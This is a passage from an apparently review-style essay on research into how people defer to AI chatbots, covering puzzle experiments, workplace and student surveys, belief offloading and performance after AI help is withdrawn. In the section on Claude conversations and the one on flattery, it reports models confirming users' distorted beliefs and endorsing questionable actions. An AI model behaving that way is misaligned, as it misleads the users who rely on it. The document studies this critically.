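Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Their accuracy rose by only about 5 points, with the chatbot accurate on about half of the puzzles. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers. In a later experiment, people reported their confidence after each puzzle, and it was no lower when the AI was wrong. They were still more often right on the puzzles where they felt surer.

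### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, where time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on the AI more, but participants with the time limit consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others. They followed faulty advice about as often as the others did (72.3% and 74.6%).

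Time pressure reduced performance less among people who used an accurate AI. Under time pressure, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right, more than people without it solved with unlimited time. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%. These participants had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

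In the third experiment, which had 450 online participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted a faulty AI, this raised the share who overrode it from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often (92.2% of the time, compared with 87.6%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. They still followed faulty advice more often than not. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

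Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people deferred to the AI simply because they thought it was accurate, feedback showing its errors should weaken that deference. Deference did fall a lot, as one would expect if people started out trusting the chatbot and then revised their opinion. The deference that remained could be surrender, or it could be trust that seven puzzles were too few to correct.

Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments (1,372 people, including a small extra online sample) and found that people who trusted AI more were more affected by whether it was right, while people who scored higher on need for cognition or a two-minute intelligence test were less affected. The results were less consistent in the separate experiments. In the first, people with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it followed faulty advice about as often as anyone else.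 In the second, neither need for cognition nor intelligence predicted whether people followed the AI. Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. People with a strong need for closure followed the AI more often in the first experiment, as Xu and colleagues' account would suggest, though they were no less accurate overall.

### When deferring pays

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures show why. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. If people behave as they did in the first experiment, access to it improves their average accuracy when

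71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

which holds when p is above about 0.36. The AI could be wrong on more than 60% of puzzles and still leave people slightly better off than working alone. Had they followed it blindly whenever they consulted it, they would have needed an AI at least as accurate as themselves, right about 46% of the time. The lower threshold reflects the fact that they rejected faulty advice more often than accurate advice.

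The third experiment allows the same calculation. Its figures for working alone are rougher, since they come from a single puzzle per person.

| | Alone | With accurate AI | With faulty AI | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, with money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

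The threshold was highest for the people who tried hardest. They overrode more faulty advice, but they also solved many more puzzles alone, so a mediocre AI could help them less.

Current AI models almost always solve puzzles like the bat and ball, so without the experimenters' interference they would clear any of these thresholds. Participants who trusted the chatbot with a short arithmetic puzzle were relying on a generally sound expectation, which the experimenters had arranged to fail. This is a fair test of whether people check, but it doesn't show that they would have been wise to check every answer, especially when checking takes effort and the puzzle is worth at most 20 cents.

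The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI. It also counts every error equally, though for a foundation, one disastrous grant may matter more than an improvement in its average. Finally, the calculation leaves out whatever people would have gained from solving the puzzles themselves.

### Reading minds from answers

Shaw and Nave classify a case as surrender when someone consults a faulty AI and gives its wrong answer, and as offloading when the person overrides the AI and gets the puzzle right. Of the trials in which people consulted a faulty AI, 73.2% were counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification uses only the final answer, but the definition of surrender concerns what happened before it. Someone who worked through the AI's rationale for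 two minutes and found it convincing is therefore counted as surrendering, while someone who already knew the puzzle and barely glanced at the reply is counted as offloading.

The choice of planted errors is also a problem, because the faulty chatbot gave the wrong answers that the puzzles already tempt people to give. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with those same answers. A participant who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" from the chatbot has followed faulty advice, but the advice may not have changed their answer.

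A rough calculation suggests how often faulty advice displaced good reasoning. Suppose the people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as the group working alone. Out of every 100 puzzles on which they consulted a faulty AI, they would have solved about 46 without it. With it, they followed the advice on 80 and overrode it on 20, so they could have solved at most 20. The faulty advice therefore reduced their correct answers by about 26, or perhaps slightly more. In most of the 80 cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would have been wrong without it. They still failed to catch the error in those cases, but the AI had not displaced good reasoning.

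The headline accuracy figures don't add much evidence about mental states either. If people followed the chatbot at the observed rates when they consulted it, were right whenever they overrode a faulty answer, and otherwise performed like people working alone, they would get 71.3% of puzzles correct with an accurate AI and 32.3% with a faulty one. The actual figures were 71.0% and 31.5%. The large gap is therefore close to what the rates of consulting and following the chatbot would produce by themselves, whether or not people thought carefully before following it.

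These doubts apply to the psychological interpretation, but not to the finding that people adopted wrong answers at high rates on puzzles they could have checked with a few seconds of arithmetic, and became more confident while doing so. The experiments did not test whether a third system explains this better than older ideas about trust and advice. Chiriatti and colleagues, whom Xu and colleagues cite, had already proposed a "System 0" for AI that processes information before intuition and deliberation begin.

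Short puzzles are also a poor match for the grant decision. Each has one right answer, which is easy to verify once someone thinks to try, and the result has no consequences beyond the session. The manager's letter would take much longer to check and has no answer key, so she might check less. But she knows her field and has to defend the decision to the losing applicant, which might make her check more. Shaw and Nave call for studies outside the laboratory and over repeated use. Surveys of people at work offer some evidence on this, though they have their own weaknesses.

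### Giving up "I don't know"

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues come closest, with five related experiments on 3,132 people. Their design avoids the problem of tempting wrong answers. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could answer, leave the box blank or write "I don't know". Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong on these questions. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced the live model with wrong answers it had given earlier.

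The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer. When there were stakes, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no stakes / stakes | 812 | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
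| 3, no stakes / stakes with reminders | 843 | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| 4, as 3, but advice appears unasked | 853 | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

The effect is large, and it appeared whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it, as they now do with AI summaries in search engines. When there were no stakes, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. So the advice replaced answers that people would have got right, as well as filling blanks with guesses. In the second experiment, again with no stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

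Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they requested advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and with AI available their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but it did not do so significantly in any of the three experiments that tested this. People became a little more willing to say it when money was involved, but those with AI remained far less willing than those without it.

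Marcoccia and colleagues argue that none of this can be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that. With equal rewards and penalties, anyone who thinks they have a better than 50% chance of being right should expect to gain by answering. People with AI and stakes in the second experiment reported an average confidence of 73.5, and given that confidence, it made sense for them to answer. However, they got only 17% of the questions right and stood to lose about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. Their mistake was trusting the advice too much, and most of their experience with chatbots would have encouraged that trust. Better models than Step 3.5 Flash often got the questions right, although all of those tested failed on Monica's car.

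The result is surprising because older research on advice found that people usually give too little weight to what others tell them. According to a review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite, people tend to move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. In much of that research, though, people state their own estimate before they hear the advice. Participants in the film experiments could read the AI's answer before forming their own, so they had less to defend. Some cognitive forcing functions make people answer first, as in the older research.

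Marcoccia and colleagues leave the cause open. People may have trusted the AI, having an answer available may have made committing to one feel less risky, or fluent wording may have reduced the uncertainty that would otherwise have made them pause. In the drift-diffusion model, trust would move the starting point towards "accept", lower perceived risk would bring the "accept" threshold closer, and fluency would add false evidence in the answer's favour. An experiment could begin to separate these explanations by giving people the same wrong answers in polished and clumsy wording, telling some of them truthfully how often the AI is right, and recording how long they take to decide.

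## Independent judgement in everyday AI use

Shaw and Nave knew which of their chatbot's answers were wrong because they had planted the errors. At work, nobody has a list of the AI's errors, so researchers have mostly asked people how they used AI and how much they thought about its output.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people from many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had used it for, and 936 examples remained after the researchers removed vague and duplicate ones. Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of these. A teacher had an image generator draw a picture about hand washing, noticed that the soap dispensers were missing, and asked again. A nurse checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics against her hospital's guidelines. A sales representative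 with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time to consider the results.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could judge the AI's output. In a regression with all three ratings, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of having thought critically. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in judging the output with 36% higher odds. For a task with the average 59% chance of critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI corresponds to a chance of about 42%, and one more point of self-confidence to about 65%. People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference after controlling for these ratings, which suggests that they decide task by task how closely to examine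 the AI's work.

### From doing the work to overseeing it

People said AI made most kinds of thinking easier. They reported less effort in understanding and organising information in 79% of the examples where that was relevant, but less effort in evaluating work in only 55%. According to Lee and colleagues, workers now spend less effort gathering information and more verifying it, and less solving a problem and more fitting the AI's solution to their needs. More generally, they move from doing a task to what the researchers call "stewardship", steering the AI and answering for the result. A lawyer complained that ChatGPT tends to invent material that supports whatever point the user is making, so he had to check it all by hand. A programmer found that adapting the AI's code to his own took more effort than writing it himself.

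Overseeing an AI's work can take as much judgement as doing the work yourself. If the foundation manager spends an hour testing the chatbot's letter against both applications, she may think as hard as if she had written it. But she needs to know enough to find its faults. Of the 319 respondents, 58 described difficulty inspecting AI output, for instance because they didn't know the subject.

Press coverage claimed more than the survey could support. In *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, an article for the news site Futurism, Al-Sibai (2025) quoted a passage about people's judgement being left "atrophied". The passage, from the introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper, summarises a 1983 argument about automation. Their survey did not test anyone's skills, and each person took it only once.

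### Confident students

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examines general habits instead of particular tasks. In spring 2025, 299 STEM students at five North American universities rated how far they agreed with statements about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and how they studied. The researchers measured reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a procedure works) and critical thinking (considering alternatives and questioning claims). They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates links between traits, each inferred from several answers.

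| Link in the model | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI → routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use → reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use → critical thinking | −0.41 |
| Routine use → need for understanding | −0.21 |

The second row means that a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average tended to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection. The indirect link between the two ends of a chain is the product of the coefficients along it. For trust and critical thinking, that is 0.64 × −0.41, or −0.26.

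Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more. In the model, this greater use linked those traits to lower scores on all three habits. Choudhuri and colleagues had not expected this, because universities usually encourage these traits. Neither seniority nor experience with AI changed the pattern.

This result may be compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that confident people thought more, because the two studies asked about different kinds of confidence. Lee and colleagues asked about confidence in doing the task without AI, whereas Choudhuri and colleagues asked about confidence with technology. A manager who has judged grants for 20 years has the first kind, and a new colleague who is good with software may have only the second. If both results hold, knowing the subject may protect a person's judgement more than knowing the tool does.

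The result for computer confidence is shaky, however. Its estimated link to routine use is between 0.06 and 0.14. Multiplied by −0.66, that would lower reflection by less than 0.1, but the paper reports a drop of 0.17. The printed intervals for need for understanding are positive, although the estimates are negative. This is probably a misprint, because median scores on all three habits fell steadily from the lightest users to the heaviest.

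The correlations between the scales are also odd. Choudhuri and colleagues estimated the size of the correlations between traits, allowing for measurement error. The estimate was 0.84 for reflection and trust in AI, but only 0.32 for reflection and need for understanding, and 0.07 for need for understanding and critical thinking. Scales that all measure willingness to think should be more closely related. Some of the strong links with AI use may therefore come from how students answered the questionnaire, although the researchers checked for this and found no problem.

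### Which way the cause runs

The most widely reported survey of this kind, Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), had 666 participants and combined questionnaires with interviews. Frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores, and a tendency to offload thinking statistically accounted for the link. In *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, Dolan (2025) reports that the pattern was stronger among younger people. The journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), headed "Error in Table", on 10 September 2025. In their review *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) still cite the association but note that the study's design cannot establish cause.

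All three surveys are cross-sectional, so they measured everything at a single point in time. Using AI may make people think less, but people who dislike effortful thinking may also use AI more. Age could also produce a link if younger people use AI more and, for unrelated reasons, score lower.

A mediation analysis tests whether one variable accounts for the link between two others, but it does not show which variable causes which. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed, on theoretical grounds, that trust leads to use and use leads to less reflection. The same correlations would appear if the chain ran the other way, with less reflective students using AI more and coming to trust it through use.

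In Lee and colleagues' survey, the nature of the task could explain much of the link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking. One respondent asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional, knew it could do this easily, and saw no need for critical thinking. Suppose half of all tasks are trivial and half are demanding, and people think critically on 30% of the trivial ones and 80% of the demanding ones, regardless of their confidence in the AI. Suppose also that they are confident in the AI on 80% of the trivial tasks and 30% of the demanding ones. They would then report critical thinking on 44% of the tasks where they were confident in the AI and 69% of the others, even though confidence had no effect. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for its stakes. They accounted for its difficulty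 only as far as self-confidence reflects it.

The surveys also measure different things. Lee and colleagues' yes-or-no question, which followed examples of critical thinking, measures whether people remember doing something they would call critical thinking. The researchers noticed that respondents sometimes confused less effort with less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. Choudhuri and colleagues' scales measure how students see their own study habits. To show that AI use changes how people think, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, randomly assign some of them to use AI.

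### Taking on a belief

People also ask AI systems what to think about policies, partners and themselves, where there is often no correct answer to check against. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, intentionally or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper requires that the person adopt the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, then reason or act on it, and continue to do so in later situations.

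In one example, someone asks a chatbot to help word a message to a partner. Getting help with the wording is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the chatbot also says that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument because of this, and the belief that the partner lacks respect influences the user's later decisions. This belief may also affect related ones, and it will affect more of them if many other beliefs depend on it.

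Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI collect arguments but decides for themselves what to believe. They also describe a manager who reviews applicants with AI rankings and gradually adopts the AI's criteria. The foundation manager would be in this position if, a year later and without the chatbot, she still ranked applicants by cost per person helped.

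The definition is inconsistent, because Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions but later allow that the first two may be enough. It also covers ordinary human influence, since people get most of their beliefs from others and a persuasive columnist can meet all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates or frames a claim the user would not have produced independently, but a good teacher does that too. Scale is a stronger reason to treat AI separately, because millions of people consult the same few models and could drift towards the same views. The paper presents no data on how often any of this happens.

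Experiments on writing assistants provide evidence for the first condition. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant configured to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them did not prevent the shift.

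These experiments can show cause because the researchers controlled which assistant people had. But people completed the attitude survey soon after writing, so the results do not show whether the new opinions lasted or affected behaviour. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants one-sided.

### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use AI outside experiments. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deferring to an AI does not in itself count as disempowerment, and neither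 does losing a skill such as navigating by the stars when satellite navigation is available.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated the potential for distorted value judgements as moderate if a user regularly asked the AI to judge what is right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically left moral judgements to it. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

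| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
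| The same, on society and culture or on health | about 5% each |
| The same, on software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software. But at 100 million conversations a day, the rate in the first row would mean 76,000 cases a day. The overall rate is also a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks about a marriage, because moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly one in 12 such conversations.

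When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it tended to do so by enthusiastically confirming what they already suspected, including elaborate stories of persecution, or by making confident claims about what another person was thinking. It seldom did so by inventing facts. When Claude made value judgements, users had nearly always asked for them, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely argued with the answer. Others had Claude write complete messages to partners and relatives and sent them unchanged. Some later regretted this and told Claude "it wasn't me".

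The rates are rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. The researchers regard their counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and say so. They found no clear case of a distorted value judgement in the main sample, which is unsurprising because a person who has absorbed someone else's values may not realise it. Researchers also cannot tell from a single conversation whether a belief lasts, which is Guingrich and colleagues' third condition.

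### Users like being agreed with

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted values or actions. The researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, which makes a low rating almost inevitable.

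Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the model, the users or the kind of conversation people chose to rate.

Users may have good reason to rate these conversations highly. Someone in distress may benefit from a clear answer, and there is no rating from the same person of a more questioning reply to compare. But companies have used such feedback to train chatbots, often through a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were, so the training signal neither simply reproduced nor corrected users' taste for agreement.

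Experiments on flattery by language models give mixed results. Riva and colleagues describe research in which models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the actions were questionable, and participants trusted the flattering models more. They also describe a study of 1,500 people making economic decisions. In that study, a measurably flattering model still brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made them more accurate on questions with an objective answer. When the experimenters made the model even more flattering, opinions converged less and people found it less useful.

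## Effort and performance right after AI help is withdrawn

If the foundation manager's chatbot is down when the next two applications arrive, she may judge them worse, or give up sooner, than if she had never had it. Experiments can test whether having the chatbot caused this, which surveys can't do. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total, in which they gave an AI to randomly chosen participants and then took it away.

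### Three problems with nobody to ask

In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with three-step sums. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with access to the problem on the screen, and it gave complete answers on request. The sidebar was then removed, and both groups were given three more problems to do without AI. The instructions had mentioned that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but participants got no warning just before it was removed.

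Participants could skip any problem by pressing a button. Their pay did not depend on how many they got right, so they could skip problems to finish sooner without losing pay. Liu and colleagues measure persistence, the willingness to keep working at something difficult, by the share of test problems skipped. They measure performance mainly by the share of test problems solved, counting a skip as a wrong answer.

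| | Experiment 1 (fractions) | Experiment 2 (fractions) | Experiment 3 (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Practice problems | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Test problems solved, after AI / without AI | 57% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 76% / 89% |
| Test problems skipped, after AI / without AI | 20% / 11% | no significant difference | 8% / 1% |

The solve rate counts skipped problems as wrong, so it combines giving up with making mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the test problems and answered 23% incorrectly, while the control group skipped 11% and answered 15% incorrectly. Extra skips therefore make up roughly half of the 17-point gap in solve rate, and extra mistakes make up the rest. *Persistence Study Results*, an online community project, reuses the fraction problems and reports skips and mistakes separately, but describes itself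 as a demonstration and not a serious replication.

### A smaller gap in a better design

Uneven exclusions probably exaggerate the effect in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. There was no pretest, so any screening for ability had to use problems on which the AI group already had help. Such screening would have removed weak solvers from the control group but not from the AI group. If the excluded people would have solved 30% of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's score to about 62% and the AI group's to about 56%, shrinking the gap from 17 percentage points to 6.

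The second experiment fixed this with three pretest problems that everyone solved before anyone had an AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples of the basic rules, and removed the sidebar when it removed the AI. The gap was 6 points. Liu and colleagues' project page gives the difference as 0.42 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second.

More people in the AI group than in the control group had missed at least one pretest problem, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who had solved all three, about 140 in each group. The AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group 85%. The AI group skipped 7% and the control group 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The better design therefore provides evidence of a modest drop in performance, but little evidence that people gave up sooner.

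The third experiment had the same safeguards but a different task. Participants read two short texts, for example one denying that esports are sports and one defending them, and chose how the second author would reply to the first. The gap was larger, at 13 points (0.42 standard deviations). But with only 168 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.73 standard deviations, so the true effect could be as small as in the second experiment.

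The difference in skipping also comes from a small number of people. The AI group skipped about 20 of its 255 test questions, and the control group skipped two or three of 249. When Liu and colleagues removed the two weakest performers from the AI group as a check, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, which was still significantly higher than the control group's (p = 0.019).

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), the closest independent test, found a smaller difference. It also used fractions, with 10 practice problems and six test problems. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and predicted that people who had practised with an AI would do worse alone. Those 137 people solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for the 146 who had practised without one, and the difference was not significant. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere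 from 11 points lower to 5 points higher for the AI group, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the 6-point gap.

Maier and colleagues suggest the result was weaker because their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full solution only to people who explicitly asked, and fewer than 40% of those who had the assistant ever did. Participants also knew from the start that they would take the test alone, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem, both of which could have helped.

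### People who asked for answers

When asked how they had used the AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of participants said they had mainly taken answers from it, 27% said they had used it for hints or explanations, and 12% reported not using it. Those who mainly took answers did worse on the test than every other group, and worse than on their own pretest. If the AI affected only them, the 6-point average gap would mean they lost about 10 points on average.

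Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that asking for hints protects people. Someone who is poor at fractions, or just wants to finish, has more reason to ask for the answer and would probably do worse on the test anyway. Maier and colleagues' data show this kind of selection. People who were less confident that they could do the task alone, and people with a low need for cognition, requested full answers more often and scored lower on the test. The pretest can't fully correct for this, since three easy problems measure ability only roughly. The fall from pretest to test is also hard to interpret, because every pretest problem took one step but two of the three test problems took more, so people could score lower without having lost any skill.

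Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Their 111 participants finished one game with a chat assistant, which had secretly been given the best next move, and then two related games alone. The more often people asked what to play, the more discs they had at the end of the assisted game (a correlation of 0.38) and the fewer in the games without help (−0.22). Telling the assistant their own reasoning ("if I go there, they can block me") was unrelated to performance in the assisted game but correlated with better play afterwards (0.36). Skill measured before the assistant was introduced did not explain these results, although a general willingness to engage with the board might.

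Li and colleagues also had 100 people play all three games without AI, as a baseline for the correlations. People with the assistant finished the first game with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, the former AI users were ahead by only a quarter of a disc. Even people who had asked for the move in at least 40% of their messages did not do significantly worse than those who had never had an AI. Only the group that reasoned aloud most differed from the baseline, finishing with 1.8 more discs per game. All participants had passed a test of writing prompts, so less practised users might have fared differently.

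### Why people might do worse

Liu and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that AI shifts people's sense of how long work should take. After a dozen problems that each took the AI seconds, two minutes with pencil and paper seems slow, though it would have seemed normal an hour earlier. They compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and stop noticing them. The shift could also reinforce itself, because each task handed over makes the next unaided one feel harder and so more tempting to hand over. With no pay at stake, people keep going out of curiosity, pride or a wish to be helpful, and a small rise in felt effort might be enough to make them skip a problem.

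Yu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why people overestimate how much time AI saves: a long task doesn't feel long with AI, but it does once the help is gone. The most direct evidence comes from Maier and colleagues, who asked people how much mental effort the unaided test had required. Former AI users rated it 7.77 on a nine-point scale and the control group 7.57, a difference in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. This is a weak test of the idea, because practising with AI had felt about as effortful as practising without it (7.55 against 7.63), so people had little chance to get used to easier work.

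According to the second explanation, people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they can do, and so judge their own ability badly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the people who had used the assistant rated their success in the unaided games higher than the control group did (2.95 against 2.51), though they had played no better. But people who overrate their own play have less reason to give up. Poor self-judgement would explain skipping only if it made people underrate themselves, and neither experiment found that.

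Simpler explanations, such as lack of practice, require no change in motivation or self-knowledge. Someone who copies 11 answers has practised fractions less than someone who worked them out. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems. A person who had solved it 10 minutes earlier might remember the steps, or just the answer, 11/20. Lack of practice can also lead people to skip problems, since it makes sense to skip a problem one doesn't know how to start. Grace Liu gave a similar account in Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, published in October 2026 after the team presented the work at a conference in San Francisco. She described the concern as the loss of desirable difficulties. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading task, because answering five questions doesn't teach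 anyone to read, although it may teach people what that type of question requires.

The control group may also have persisted partly because of its instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers urged that group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the AI.

Annoyance may also explain the drop, since a person who loses a helpful tool halfway through a job could put in less effort for a few minutes. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* makes a related argument, that the drop is "extinction", the decline of a behaviour once its reward stops. But the AI had rewarded people for asking it questions, so extinction alone does not predict that they will give up on fractions. The control group lost a sidebar of three worked examples, which was meant to account for the disruption, but everyone had already seen those examples, so losing them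 is very different from losing an assistant that does the work.

Low stakes could matter most of all. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) paid 1,174 adults in Argentina up to about 18 dollars, depending on how well they did. The maximum was more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage. Participants diagnosed a business problem with or without an AI, then answered questions about it alone. Those who had used the AI did no worse on these questions, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Scores were highest among people who had used the AI heavily and also worked hard at the task themselves. But because the questions were about the same problem, people could repeat the AI's diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' participants had to solve new problems, apart from the one repeated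 fraction, and the two results may differ for that reason rather than because of the money. Wu and colleagues also paid participants for correct answers, in their case to logic puzzles. After the AI was gone, accuracy hardly differed between groups, though people who had had cheap help were slower.

An experiment could separate several of these explanations by randomly assigning half the participants to be paid for correct test answers and, independently, half to take a day's break before the test. Pay should remove a drop caused by low stakes, and a break should remove one caused by annoyance. A drop caused by lack of practice should remain even with both pay and a break.

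### Days and months later

Liu and colleagues tested people moments after taking the AI away, so the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) was wrong to report that the AI had harmed their results "in the long run". How long the drop lasts could depend on its cause. Irritation would pass by the evening. The effects of a lack of practice would last until the person practised, and would add up if they never did. A changed sense of how long work should take might reset after a few problems solved alone, or become more entrenched with every day of AI use. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, but warn that if it persists, months or years of daily use could do damage that is hard to reverse.

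No team appears to have repeated their test after a delay. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a one-week follow-up on a different task, fact-checking, in which people in three countries had help from a chatbot or simpler aids. A week later, no form of help had produced a significant lasting gain in telling true claims from false ones. The chatbot group had declined relative to the control group, and the difference was significant in some analyses and borderline in others. The decline is measured from the first session, so it may partly reflect a temporary benefit wearing off. The study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the help affected persistence.

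Longer studies address other questions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* follows an online learning platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release, without random assignment. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Participation may have fallen because students persisted less, or because they took their questions to the tutor instead.

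## Learning new skills with AI

Most adults learned fractions years before they could have taken part in Liu and colleagues' experiments. People who are learning something for the first time have more to lose from a finished answer, because working it out is how the skill forms. Take an exercise from a Turkish high school: find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and runs parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student has to

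1. find the slope of the given line, which is 2/3
2. remember that parallel lines have the same slope
3. write the new line as y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2)
4. simplify this to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

In the first step, students often see "2x" and mistakenly take the slope to be 2. A student who works out what went wrong corrects a misunderstanding that would have caused errors in the next exercise too. The second step is retrieval, bringing a fact back from memory, which makes it easier to recall next time.

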